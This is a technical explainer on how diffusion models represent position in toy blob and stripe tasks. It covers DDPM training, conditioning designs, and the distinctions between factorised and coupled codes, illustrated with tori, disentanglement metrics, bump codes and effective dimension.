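# Factorised, continuous and piecewise representations in diffusion models

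## Diffusion models and the places where their representations are read

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by removing noise. During training, it receives images with random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. After training, it can start from noise alone and produce a new image step by step. Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026) presents diffusion models as the basis of today's best image generators. Most of these models also take an input, such as a sentence or a class name, that specifies what to draw.

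A well-trained diffusion model can draw a dark blob centred at x = 16, y = 5 on a white square of 32 × 32 pixels when given those coordinates. It must represent both coordinates in some form within its layers to place the blob correctly. The network might encode x = 16 and y = 5 as separate pieces that can combine with other pieces (a factorised representation), or it might encode the position (16, 5) as one indivisible item (a coupled representation). For x alone, the internal code for 16 might be similar to the code for 17, or the two might be unrelated.

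### The blob and the stripes

The blob task comes from a group at MIT. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, trained small diffusion models on two sorts of grey image, a single blob (they call it a Gaussian bump) and a pair of crossing stripes. Both use the same bell-shaped profile, g(d) = exp(−d²/4σ²), where d is a distance in pixels and σ sets the width. If darkness runs from 0 (white) to 1 (black), the pixel in column i and row j of an image centred at (x, y) has

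- for the blob: darkness = g(i − x) · g(j − y)
- for the stripes: darkness = ½ · [g(i − x) + g(j − y)]

With the usual setting σ = 1, the blob's darkness falls to 78% of its central value one pixel away along a row or column, and to about 2% four pixels away. Row numbers start at the top, so the blob at (16, 5) is halfway across the image and near its upper edge. In the standard training set, the centre varies in steps of a tenth of a pixel in each direction, which gives 320 × 320 = 102,400 images.

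A stripe image is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. A blob is the product of two such parts, so a pixel is dark only if it is close to the centre in both directions. A network that keeps x and y completely separate in some layer can therefore produce the stripes by adding two images, but to produce the blob, a later layer still has to multiply.

Real photographs have far more than two properties, and nobody has a complete list of them. In the blob task, the experimenter knows every property of every image and can remove any position from the training data. The models also train quickly. Liang and colleagues report that an average training run took about six hours, whereas Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, report that training the strongest diffusion models of their day took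 the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

### From noise to picture

Liang and colleagues use the training recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It starts from a clean image x_0 and defines a sequence of ever noisier versions x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_T, with T = 1,000 in the original paper. Step t adds Gaussian noise of variance β_t, and β_t grows from 0.0001 to 0.02 along the sequence. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because their combined effect has a closed form:

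x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of independent standard Gaussian noise, one number per pixel, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the multiplier on the clean image falls to about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, when almost none of the image remains.

A training step then goes as follows. The program picks an image with its request c, picks a step t at random, draws the noise ε and mixes the two into x_t. The network receives x_t, t and c and returns its estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, c), where θ stands for the network's weights. The loss is the mean squared error of that estimate:

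L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

(Liang and colleagues print x_0 where x_t should stand inside ε_θ. This is presumably a slip, since a network that received the clean image would have nothing to denoise.)

The blob task has a known ideal answer because only one picture shows a blob of the given width at (16, 5). The best estimate of the noise is therefore what remains of x_t after subtracting that picture, suitably scaled. Under heavy noise, the blob in x_t is too faint to locate, so the network has to work out from c alone where to subtract it. Under light noise, the blob is visible in x_t, so the network can get the blob's position from either x_t or c.

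To generate an image, the program fills x_T with pure noise and runs the sequence backwards. At every step the network estimates the noise, and the program removes a portion of it and adds back a little fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)] + σ_t · z

In this formula, α_t = 1 − β_t, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t is the size of the noise added at step t (unrelated to the width of the blob). The last step adds no noise.

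Large models usually use classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the request more closely. In the version described in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), the program occasionally replaces the request with a blank during training. During sampling, the network makes one estimate with the request and one with the blank. The program subtracts the blank estimate from the other, multiplies the difference by a number s greater than 1, and adds the result to the blank estimate.

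### How the request enters the network

The loss does not determine the architecture of the network that computes ε_θ, but two designs dominate the literature. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages to a small array, then enlarges it back to full size. Skip connections pass activations directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so fine detail does not have to pass through the small array. The network uses the same weights at every step and takes an encoding of t as input to identify the step.

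The blob models are U-Nets with three shrinking and three enlarging blocks, with layers of self-attention (an operation that lets distant parts of the image exchange information) in between. Each block receives a vector with three equally long parts: a code for t, a code for x and a code for y. Each code is a positional encoding, which turns a number into a list of values that change smoothly with it, so that 16 and 16.1 receive nearly the same list. Liang and colleagues chose this over a trainable embedding to keep the position inputs continuous. The input is therefore both factorised and continuous, so if this structure is missing deeper in the network, the network's own processing has changed it.

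Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts its input into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), marks each token with its position, and passes the whole sequence through a stack of identical blocks. They compared four ways to bring in the step t and a class label c:

- as two extra tokens in the sequence;
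- through cross-attention, a separate layer in which the image tokens look up the condition;
- through adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN), where a small network computes from t and c the factors that rescale and shift the activations in each block;
- through adaLN-Zero, which adds a gate that starts at zero, so that each block at first passes its input through unchanged.

The last option performed best. After 400,000 training steps, its FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was nearly half that of the extra-token version. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) stresses that adaLN applies the same rescaling and shift to every token. In the blob example, a request for x = 16 sent through adaLN would therefore reach all the patches alike, and a patch could darken or stay white only by combining the request with its own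 position mark. Cross-attention, by contrast, lets different places in the image draw on different words. In Rombach and colleagues' version, each location forms a query from its own activations, compares it with the parts of the encoded request, and takes a weighted mixture of them.

According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), transformers have replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. Some of these models, such as PixArt-α, bring in text through cross-attention, while MMDiT uses separate weights for text and images but processes both in a joint attention step. Most detailed studies of factorised and continuous codes use small U-Nets, so their results may not apply to current systems.

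### Four things called "latent"

Papers on diffusion models use the word "latent" for at least four different objects, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

Ho and colleagues call the noised images x_1 to x_T latents. The starting noise x_T matters most in practice. It has the same size as the image (32 × 32 numbers in the blob task), varies from one sample to the next, and carries no information about the request.

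Rombach and colleagues first train an encoder E that maps a picture x to a smaller array z = E(x), and a decoder D that maps z back to a picture. This compressed image z is the "latent" in latent diffusion. The diffusion model then works entirely on z, with the same loss as before and z_t in place of x_t. In Peebles and Xie's models, a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes an array of 32 × 32 × 4. The blob models work directly on pixels.

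The *conditioning code* is the vector that encodes the request for the network. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses "latents" for a hand-built code of this kind. The code can represent the same position as one active unit out of many (one-hot), a small hump of activity centred on the right unit, a positional encoding, or a ramp, in which a single unit's value rises with x. All of these forms keep x and y in separate units, but later layers may not.

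*Hidden activations* are the numbers that a layer inside the denoising network outputs while it processes an input. They are the main subject here, and "representation" on its own means the vector of activations at a chosen layer.

Peebles and Xie's largest model has 28 blocks from which a representation could be read. With 2 × 2 patches, it splits the compressed image into 256 tokens of 1,152 numbers each, so every block outputs almost 300,000 numbers at each sampling step. In their blob models, Liang and colleagues read one layer (the fourth, in their numbering) at the last sampling step. They avoided the narrow middle of the U-Net because its signal was weak in most runs, which they attributed to the skip connections. They requested 1,024 positions on a 32 × 32 grid and recorded one activation vector for each. The representation is therefore a cloud of 1,024 points in a high-dimensional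 space, each with a known x and y, and questions about its form are questions about the cloud's geometry.

By the last step, the blob is plainly visible in the network's input, so order in the activations read there could come from the picture as much as from the request. Liang and colleagues report no noticeable difference at other steps, which eases this worry, but they give no figures for the comparison.

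### Why the form of the code matters

The practical argument for factorised codes is that they may require less training data. Suppose images vary in K independent properties and each property takes N distinguishable values. A model that treats every combination as a separate item may need roughly N^K examples, while one that learns each property separately might need about K × N. For the blob, with K = 2 and 32 positions in each direction, that is 1,024 examples compared with 64. If size and shade also vary, with 32 values each, it is more than a million compared with 128.

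*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024), a workshop paper that preceded the main study, sketched how the coupled and factorised solutions could produce a blob. The coupled solution would place a finished blob at a memorised position. The factorised solution would form one band at the correct x and another at the correct y, then keep the area where they cross.

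The smaller count is unproven. Liang and colleagues say only that as few as K × N samples "might suffice", and the figure excludes any examples a model needs to learn how the parts fit together. It also treats N as fixed. A factorised code removes the exponent, but the model still has to see every value of every property unless it can interpolate between those it has seen, which would require some continuity in the code for each property. The two questions about form therefore correspond to two separate savings in samples.

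### Three kinds of unseen request

A request is out of distribution (OOD) when the training data do not cover it, and this can happen in more than one way. Suppose the training images show blobs at every pairing of x = 5, 10 and 20 with y = 5, 10 and 20, except (20, 20).

| | x = 5 | x = 10 | x = 15 | x = 20 | x = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 5** | seen | seen | interpolation | seen | extrapolation |
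| **y = 10** | seen | seen | interpolation | seen | extrapolation |
| **y = 20** | seen | seen | interpolation | composition | extrapolation |

*Composition* means generating a new pairing of familiar values, such as a blob at x = 20 and y = 20 when the model has drawn blobs at each of those coordinates but never at both together. *Interpolation* means generating a value that never occurred but lies between values that did. *Extrapolation* means generating a value beyond the range. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark on these distinctions for the reverse task, recovering the properties from an image. They withheld a corner of the grid to test composition, values at regular intervals to test interpolation, and all values above a threshold to test extrapolation.

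Experiments do not always separate the three abilities. In the workshop paper, Liang and colleagues removed a square from the middle of the grid of training positions, but every x and every y still appeared somewhere in training. By the definitions above, generating an image at a position inside the hole is composition. But because trained positions surround the hole, a model with a coupled but smooth map of the plane could also fill it without separating x from y. Liang and colleagues therefore left open which ability explained their models' success there. For the main study, they withheld every image with x or y between 13 and 19 from the stripe data, so that a value such as x = 16 never appeared in training in any pairing. On this harder test, their models composed much better than they interpolated.

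## What it means for a representation to be factorised

Write f(x, y) for the activation vector that Liang and colleagues recorded from their blob model at position (x, y) on the 32 × 32 grid. The representation is factorised if it has the form

f(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y)

Here m is a fixed vector, a(x) depends only on x, b(y) depends only on y, and every a(x) is perpendicular to every b(y). The parts for x and y then lie in orthogonal subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding the vectors in a given group.

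In such a representation, moving the blob from x = 10 to x = 16 changes the vector by a(16) − a(10), whatever y is. Three known vectors then determine a fourth: f(16, 20) = f(16, 5) + f(10, 20) − f(10, 5). If the x and y parts are perpendicular, a later layer can recover the x part alone by projecting onto the x subspace. If they aren't, it may be impossible to separate them. For example, the single number x + y is the same for (10, 20) and (20, 10).

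Skewed subspaces are easier to fix than a failure of additivity, because whether subspaces are perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product. For a closely related definition, *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) constructs an inner product that makes the subspaces of different factors mutually orthogonal. In a network, a single weight matrix could also make them orthogonal. But if the code is not additive, a weight matrix can only remove the mixture by discarding the directions that contain it.

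### The interaction term

Real activations rarely fit the formula exactly, so it helps to write any representation as

f(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Averaging gives the parts. The mean of all 1,024 vectors is m. The mean of the 32 vectors with x = 16, minus m, is a(16), and the same procedure along the rows gives b. The remainder, c(x, y), is the interaction term. On a complete grid the variance splits without overlap, with E standing for the average over all positions:

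E|f − m|² = E|a|² + E|b|² + E|c|²

The interaction share, E|c|² / E|f − m|², then measures how strongly the factors are coupled. It is zero for any additive code, perpendicular or not, so perpendicularity needs a separate check.

If a layer has 1,024 units and each position on a 32 × 32 grid switches on only its own unit, the interaction share is 31/33, or 94%. If the layer instead has 32 units for x and another 32 for y, and each position switches on one of each, the share is zero. Shares from grids of different sizes are not comparable, because the code with one unit per position has an interaction share of only a third on a 2 × 2 grid.

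In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) applied the same averaging to image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector. They first restricted the vectors to the directions that linear classifiers use and rescaled them so that a few large directions could not dominate. Their score, R², is one minus the interaction share. It was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so interaction made up around half the variance in the resulting vectors.

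### Why a flat sheet cannot settle the matter

For ordinary blob images, the shape of the cloud of vectors doesn't show whether the representation is factorised. If the network represents x along one straight line and y along another, perpendicular to it, the cloud is the product of two lines, which is a plane. The cloud is also a plane if the network treats position as a single two-dimensional quantity and maps the square faithfully. Liang and colleagues point out that the two clouds have the same topology and geometry.

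A flat sheet satisfies the additive definition for x and y, but also for other pairs of coordinates. For example, it is the sum of a part that depends only on p = x + y and a part that depends only on q = x − y. Its shape is therefore no evidence that the network separates x from y in particular.

Liang and colleagues avoided this by joining opposite edges of the image, so a blob that leaves on the right comes back on the left, and one that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. Each coordinate then runs around a circle, with angles u = 2πx/32 and v = 2πy/32. The set of positions is the product of these two circles, which is a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut).

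A network trained on wrapped images does not necessarily close the loops internally. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) trained a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it) on a wrapped world where an object moves on a grid and changes colour. The network gave each property its own axis but laid the values out along a line, losing the wrap. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) reports that the same kind of autoencoder, given four dimensions, ignored two of them and arranged the observations in a flat grid. Experimenters therefore need to establish that the cloud is a torus before asking which torus it is.

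### Two tori

The *Clifford torus* lies in four dimensions:

(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v)

The first two coordinates of the Clifford torus depend only on u and the last two only on v. The mean is zero, the two parts are perpendicular, and there is no residual term, so the torus is factorised. Unlike the flat sheet, it is not additive in the diagonal coordinates p = u + v and q = u − v, because cos u becomes cos(p/2) cos(q/2) − sin(p/2) sin(q/2), where each term depends on both p and q.

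The *ordinary torus* is the doughnut surface in three dimensions. With a radius of 2 from the centre to the middle of the tube and a radius of 1 for the tube itself, its points are

((2 + cos v) cos u, (2 + cos v) sin u, sin v)

Here u runs around the hole and v around the tube. At v = 0 the point is on the outer rim, 3 units from the axis, and at v = π it is on the inner rim, 1 unit away. The same step in u therefore moves the point three times as far at v = 0 as at v = π. In a factorised representation the step would have the same length everywhere, so this torus is coupled.

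Averaging over the surface gives a(u) = (2 cos u, 2 sin u, 0), b(v) = (0, 0, sin v) and c(u, v) = (cos v cos u, cos v sin u, 0). Their variances are 4, ½ and ½, so the interaction share is 10%. For any given u, the additive part is the same on the outer and inner rims, because sin v is zero on both. Only the interaction term contains cos v, which distinguishes them. In a thinner doughnut, with a radius of 10 instead of 2, the interaction share falls to 0.5%, but the additive part is still the same on both rims. A small interaction share therefore does not guarantee that the additive part contains everything about each factor.

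Coupling has an advantage, since the ordinary torus needs one fewer dimension. Liang and colleagues used the two shapes as reference points for their trained model.

### Other published definitions on the same shapes

Researchers have proposed many tests of separation, and they disagree about these two tori.

| Measure | What it tests | Clifford torus | Ordinary torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction share | variance outside the additive form | 0% | 10% |
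| Mutual information gap | whether a single coordinate holds each factor | 0 | above 0 |
| Linear probe R² for cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v | whether a linear readout recovers each factor | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.89, 0.89, 0, 1 |
| Linear symmetry-based definition | whether each kind of shift acts linearly on a subspace of its own | satisfied | not satisfied |
| Jacobian score | whether small steps in u and v are perpendicular | 1 | 1 |

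Many disentanglement scores are axis-aligned, meaning that they examine the individual coordinates of a representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six of them. One, the mutual information gap, finds the coordinate most informative about each factor and measures how much more informative it is than the second-best coordinate. On the Clifford torus, cos u and sin u are equally informative about u, so the gap for u is zero, as is the gap for v. A perfectly factorised code therefore gets the lowest possible score. On the ordinary torus, one coordinate depends only on sin v, and it is clearly the most informative about v once the values are sorted into a modest number of bins. The ordinary torus therefore scores higher, even though it couples u and v.

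The cause is the assumption that one factor should occupy one coordinate. Higgins and colleagues call this property compactness and describe it as a point of disagreement in the field. A circle cannot fit on a line without a cut or a fold, so a circular factor needs at least two coordinates. Another score, modularity, requires only that each coordinate depend on at most one factor, and the Clifford torus meets this requirement. Rotating the axes so that they mix u with v would lower this score too, even though the shape stays the same. There is no particular reason for factors to line up with single units in a trained network, so axis-aligned scores can miss factorisation.

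A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a factor from the activations. For angles, the natural targets are the sine and cosine, because the angle itself jumps from 360° back to 0°. On the Clifford torus, all four targets are coordinates, so the probes predict them exactly. On the ordinary torus, the probe for sin v is also exact, and the best linear probe for cos u or sin u explains 8/9 of its variance. However, cos v is uncorrelated with all three coordinates, so a linear probe explains none of its variance.

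Probes can also succeed on a thoroughly coupled code. In the layer with one unit for each of the 1,024 positions, a probe that gives each unit a weight equal to its x value reads x perfectly, despite an interaction share of 94%. The probe would fail at a position left out of its fitting data, because that position's unit would have no useful weight. A good probe score is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from combinations not used to fit the probe. Uselis and colleagues tested their probes this way, fitting them on 10% of the combinations and scoring them on others.

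**The symmetry-based definition.** Higgins and colleagues replace the vague idea of a factor with transformations that change one property of the world and leave the rest alone. In the wrapped blob task these are horizontal and vertical shifts. The horizontal shifts form a group, because any two of them combine into another and each has an inverse, and so do the vertical ones. A representation is disentangled with respect to these two groups if it meets three conditions:

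- every shift g of the world has a matching action on the representation;
- shifting the world and then encoding it gives the same vector as encoding it and then applying the matching action, or f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every state w of the world;
- the representation space splits into subspaces, each affected by one group and untouched by the other.

In the *linear* version, each action must also be a matrix multiplication. Higgins and colleagues' worked example has three circular factors, and removing colour leaves the Clifford torus. A horizontal shift by one pixel rotates the first pair of coordinates by 2π/32 and leaves the second pair unchanged. The ordinary torus does not meet the definition even without the linear condition, because no direction in its three-dimensional space depends on u alone.

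Under this definition, whether a representation is disentangled depends on how the world is split into factors. A code that mixes x with y but keeps colour separate is disentangled if the factors are position and colour, but entangled if they are x, y and colour. No representation can disentangle rotations around the three axes in this sense, because they do not form independent groups. Turning an object 90° around one axis and then 90° around another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

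For two circular factors, the linear version implies the additive form. If vertical shifts leave the x subspace unchanged, the vector's component in that subspace can depend only on x. Neither definition requires nearby values to have nearby codes. The layer with 32 units for x and 32 for y satisfies both definitions, since a shift by one pixel moves the activity from one unit to another. But its codes for x = 16 and x = 17 are as far apart as its codes for x = 16 and x = 30.

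**The Jacobian score.** In their 2025 paper on hand-built codes, Liang and colleagues measured factorisation with derivatives. They differentiate the representation with respect to x and y and collect the dot products of the results in a 2 × 2 matrix g. The entry g_xx is the squared speed at which the representation changes with x, g_yy is the same for y, and g_xy is the dot product of the two directions of change. The score is

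1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

On the Clifford torus, g_uu = g_vv = 1 and g_uv = 0. On the ordinary torus, g_uu = (2 + cos v)² and g_vv = 1, but g_uv is again 0 because the circles around the hole always cross the circles around the tube at right angles. The score is therefore 1 at every point of both shapes. It measures only whether small steps in the two factors are perpendicular at each point, which can be true everywhere on a coupled surface like the ordinary torus.

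The coupling appears in g_uu, which ranges from 1 to 9 as v changes. In a factorised representation, g_uu cannot depend on v. Liang and colleagues also plotted the local area of the surface, √det g, which is constant on the Clifford torus but varies threefold on the ordinary torus, so the score and the area together are more informative than the score alone.

The score also cannot fall below 0.5, even when the two directions coincide, because |g_xy| can never exceed half of g_xx + g_yy. If the directions coincide but the representation changes ten times as fast with x as with y, the score is 0.90. So when the score is tracked from layer to layer in a network, as Liang and colleagues did, a value of 0.9 is weaker evidence of separation than it looks.

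### Factorised kernels: sums and products

Some papers describe a representation through its *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The simplest choice is the dot product of their representations. If the codes for x and y sit side by side in separate coordinates, the dot product is a sum:

K = k_x(x, x′) + k_y(y, y′)

A *conjunctive* code instead multiplies every entry of the x code by every entry of the y code, and its kernel is a product:

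K = k_x(x, x′) · k_y(y, y′)

Both kernels are built from one function of x and one function of y, and writers call either one "factorised", but the representations behind them are very different. The conjunctive counterpart of the Clifford torus is (cos u cos v, cos u sin v, sin u cos v, sin u sin v). Averaging any of these entries over u or over v gives zero, so a and b vanish and the interaction share is 100%. Higgins and colleagues' linear definition explicitly excludes codes of this type. Their size also grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten circular factors need 20 numbers side by side but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in conjunctive form. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022), which uses a product construction, acknowledges this growth as a limitation.

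The appendix to the 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues uses both senses. It calls a kernel "purely factorized" if it is a single product, and measures mixing by the number of product terms. By that count, the side-by-side kernel is the more mixed of the two, since it needs two terms (k_x times 1, plus 1 times k_y). But the appendix also describes pure memorisation as a single term that involves all the factors, which is again a single product. The code with one unit per position is an example, because its kernel is 1 when both coordinates match and 0 otherwise. The appendix also proposes measuring the fraction of the kernel's weight in terms that involve only one factor, which is closer to the additive definition used here.

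Each blob is the product of a horizontal and a vertical profile, so the blob images have a product kernel: the overlap between two images is the overlap of their horizontal profiles times the overlap of their vertical profiles. Yet if a layer just contained the finished picture, its representation would be coupled. The interaction share of the pixels is 73% for wrapped 32 × 32 blob images with σ = 1, and zero for the crossing stripes.

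Taking the logarithm of every pixel's darkness turns the blob's product into a sum, which removes the interaction. Liang and colleagues' most general definition counts a representation as factorised if *any* invertible transformation separates the factors, so the blob pixels qualify. This definition is more useful for judging whether the information is still separable in principle than whether the next layer can add and swap the parts directly, which the additive form guarantees.

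### Why unlabelled images are not enough

All these measures assume that the factors have already been specified. Locatello and colleagues proved that a learner cannot, in general, find them from images alone. If independent factors z generate the images, infinitely many invertible maps turn z into variables z′ that have the same distribution as z but each depend on every factor in z. A model based on z′ produces exactly the same distribution of images, so no number of images is enough to determine whether z or z′ is right.

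With two independent standard Gaussian factors, the construction is a rotation. The variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and each mixes both originals. If blob positions are spread evenly over a square, one can map each coordinate to a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair, and map the results back to the square. The new coordinates are again independent and evenly spread, but changing either one moves the blob both horizontally and vertically.

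The theorem covers statistically independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Learning can still succeed if something else about the model and the data favours the right factors. To see how much existing methods benefited from this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the regularisation strength raised this to 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

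*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) presents the symmetry-based definition as a way around the impossibility result, because it is based on a product of transformation groups rather than probability distributions. The paper adds that the definition gives no obvious method for finding those groups. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover them by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

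Diffusion models that receive factor labels avoid part of the problem. The blob network receives x and y with every training image, so scrambled coordinates would contradict the labels even if they explained the images equally well. But the training loss depends only on the network's estimate of the noise, so it doesn't directly constrain the hidden layers. A network could mix x and y in an early layer and still produce the same outputs as one that keeps them separate throughout.

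## Continuous, piecewise and category-like codes for one factor

The additive form f(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y) does not specify the shape of a(x). Its 32 vectors could lie along a line in the order of the positions, or they could point in 32 unrelated directions. Both are factorised as long as the vectors stay in their own subspace, but they differ in how well a later layer can handle a position missing from training.

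### Five codes for 32 positions

Let x run from 1 to 32. A network could represent it in any of these ways:

- *Ramp:* one number, x/32.
- *Circle:* two numbers, cos u and sin u, with u = 2πx/32.
- *Overlapping bumps:* 32 units, each with a preferred position m. The activity of unit m is exp(−(x − m)²/4s²), which is 1 at the preferred position and fades on either side over a distance set by the width s.
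- *Patches:* four numbers, (1, x/16, 0, 0) for positions 1 to 16 and (0, 0, 1, (x − 16)/16) for positions 17 to 32. Each half has a marker and a ramp of its own.
- *One-hot:* 32 units, of which only unit x is active.

The circle joins position 32 to position 1. The calculations below also treat the positions as a ring for the bumps and the one-hot units, but as a line for the ramp and the patches.

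Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that bump codes are the textbook model of how groups of neurons represent a quantity such as the orientation of an edge. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a large language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that it represents character counts on low-dimensional curved manifolds, which families of features divide up much as place cells (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot) divide up a room.

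These names describe the geometry of the code, not the behaviour of single units. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that rotating all the activity vectors together changes every unit's response curve but none of the distances between vectors. So a layer can have the geometry of a bump code even if none of its units has a bump-shaped response curve.

### Connected, smooth and aligned

The word "continuous" can refer to three different properties:

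- A code is *connected* if a small change in x always makes a small change in the vector, so that the code follows one unbroken curve.
- It is *smooth* if the curve has no corners, so that its direction changes gradually.
- It is *aligned* if the same step in x moves the vector in the same direction everywhere, so that the curve is straight.

Only the ramp has all three properties. The circle is connected and smooth but not fully aligned, since its direction turns by 11.25° with each step and steps on opposite sides point in opposite directions. No code for a ring can be fully aligned, because a straight line never returns to its start.

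A set of 32 separate vectors is not a curve, so a test for gaps needs a rule for which vectors count as neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, link two vectors if the distance between them is below a threshold. The links describe the code's topology, and the distances describe its geometry. For the ramp, a threshold just above the distance between adjacent vectors links the positions in a chain from 1 to 32.

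The same rule splits the patch code in two. Neighbouring positions within a patch are 1/16 apart, but positions 16 and 17 are 1.73 apart, almost 28 times as far. Raising the threshold doesn't restore the order, because the first link to form between the patches joins 17 to 1 rather than to 16. In the one-hot code, every pair of positions is √2 apart, so any threshold links either all the pairs or none, and the code contains no order.

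The shape of the cloud alone does not establish connectedness in this sense. If a network placed the 32 positions on a circle in random order, the cloud would look the same, but 16 and 17 could be on opposite sides. In their workshop paper, Liang and colleagues saw something like this partway through training, when the representation formed a roughly two-dimensional sheet with the positions out of order. The models typically drew a single blob at that stage, but in the wrong place.

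### Why a smooth code can resemble a set of labels

The bump code is the least obvious of the five. To measure the similarity of two positions a distance D apart, take the dot product of their activity vectors and divide by the vectors' lengths. For each unit m, the exponents of the two bumps add up, and

(x − m)² + (x′ − m)² = 2(m − midpoint)² + D²/2

Summed over all units, the first term contributes practically the same amount for every pair of positions. Only the second depends on D, so

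similarity = exp(−D²/8s²)

Zheng, Ramasinghe and Lucey (2021), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding*, derive the same formula in different notation (their σ is √2 times s). With s = 1 pixel and vectors scaled to length 1, the bump code has these values:

| Distance between positions (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Distance between vectors | 0.48 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
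| Cosine between one-pixel steps starting that far apart | 0.67 | 0.03 | −0.39 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The code is connected and smooth. If the position moves by a tenth of a pixel, the similarity is still 0.999, and two successive steps of that size have a cosine of 0.996. But the curve bends so quickly that a one-pixel step starting at 16 is almost perpendicular to one starting at 18. The vectors for positions six pixels apart have almost nothing in common, as in the one-hot code. The distance between vectors also stops growing at about that point, so the vector for 16 is about as far from the vector for 22 as it is from the vector for 32.

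Comparing only neighbouring positions would miss this. If the circle is enlarged until its steps are as long as those of the bump code, the two codes distinguish 16 from 17 equally well, but opposite positions are 4.95 apart on the circle and only 1.41 apart in the bump code. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the general point that Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely a code separates adjacent values, constrains a code's local geometry but does not determine its global geometry.

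### Effective dimension

A common summary of this geometry is the *effective dimension*. Principal component analysis (PCA) splits the variance of a cloud among perpendicular directions, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective dimension is n. It is 2 for the circle and 31 for the one-hot code, because subtracting the mean removes one of the code's 32 dimensions.

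For bumps on a ring, the principal directions correspond to cosine and sine waves around the ring, one of each for every whole number of cycles k from 1 to 15. With s = 1, their variances are proportional to exp(−2(2πk/32)²), or about exp(−0.077k²). This is 0.93 for one cycle, 0.50 for three and less than 0.01 for eight. The variances sum to 5.38 and their squares to 3.51, so the effective dimension is 5.38²/3.51, or about 8.2.

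Widening the bumps moves the code from something close to one-hot labels to something close to a circle. At s = 0.25 the effective dimension is 30.9, nearly that of one-hot labels. At s = 2 it is 3.8, and at s = 4 it is 2.1, nearly that of a circle. So there is no sharp boundary between a continuous code and a category-like one.

A factorised representation with two such codes of equal variance has twice the effective dimension of a single code, which gives 4 for two circles, about 16 for two bump codes with s = 1, and 62 for two sets of one-hot labels. Liang and colleagues measured an effective dimension of about 7 in their model of wrapped blobs, which is between the values for two circles and two bump codes.

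A low effective dimension doesn't show that a code is connected or ordered. The patch code has a gap between its two patches, but its effective dimension is only 1.2, because most of the variance lies along the one direction that separates them. Shuffling the positions also leaves the effective dimension unchanged.

### What each code predicts for an unseen position

Suppose a later layer computes a weighted sum of the units and learns its weights from some of the positions. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, show that the output at a position x is then

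output(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training positions, K is the dot product of two codes, and training sets the coefficients α to fit the training targets. The readout can therefore respond to an unseen position only through its similarity to the positions in training.

In a one-hot code, position 16 has zero similarity to every other position, so if it is missing from training, the output there is zero regardless of what the readout has learned at other positions. In the learning rule that Bordelon and Pehlevan analyse, a weight changes only when its unit is active, and unit 16 is never active during training.

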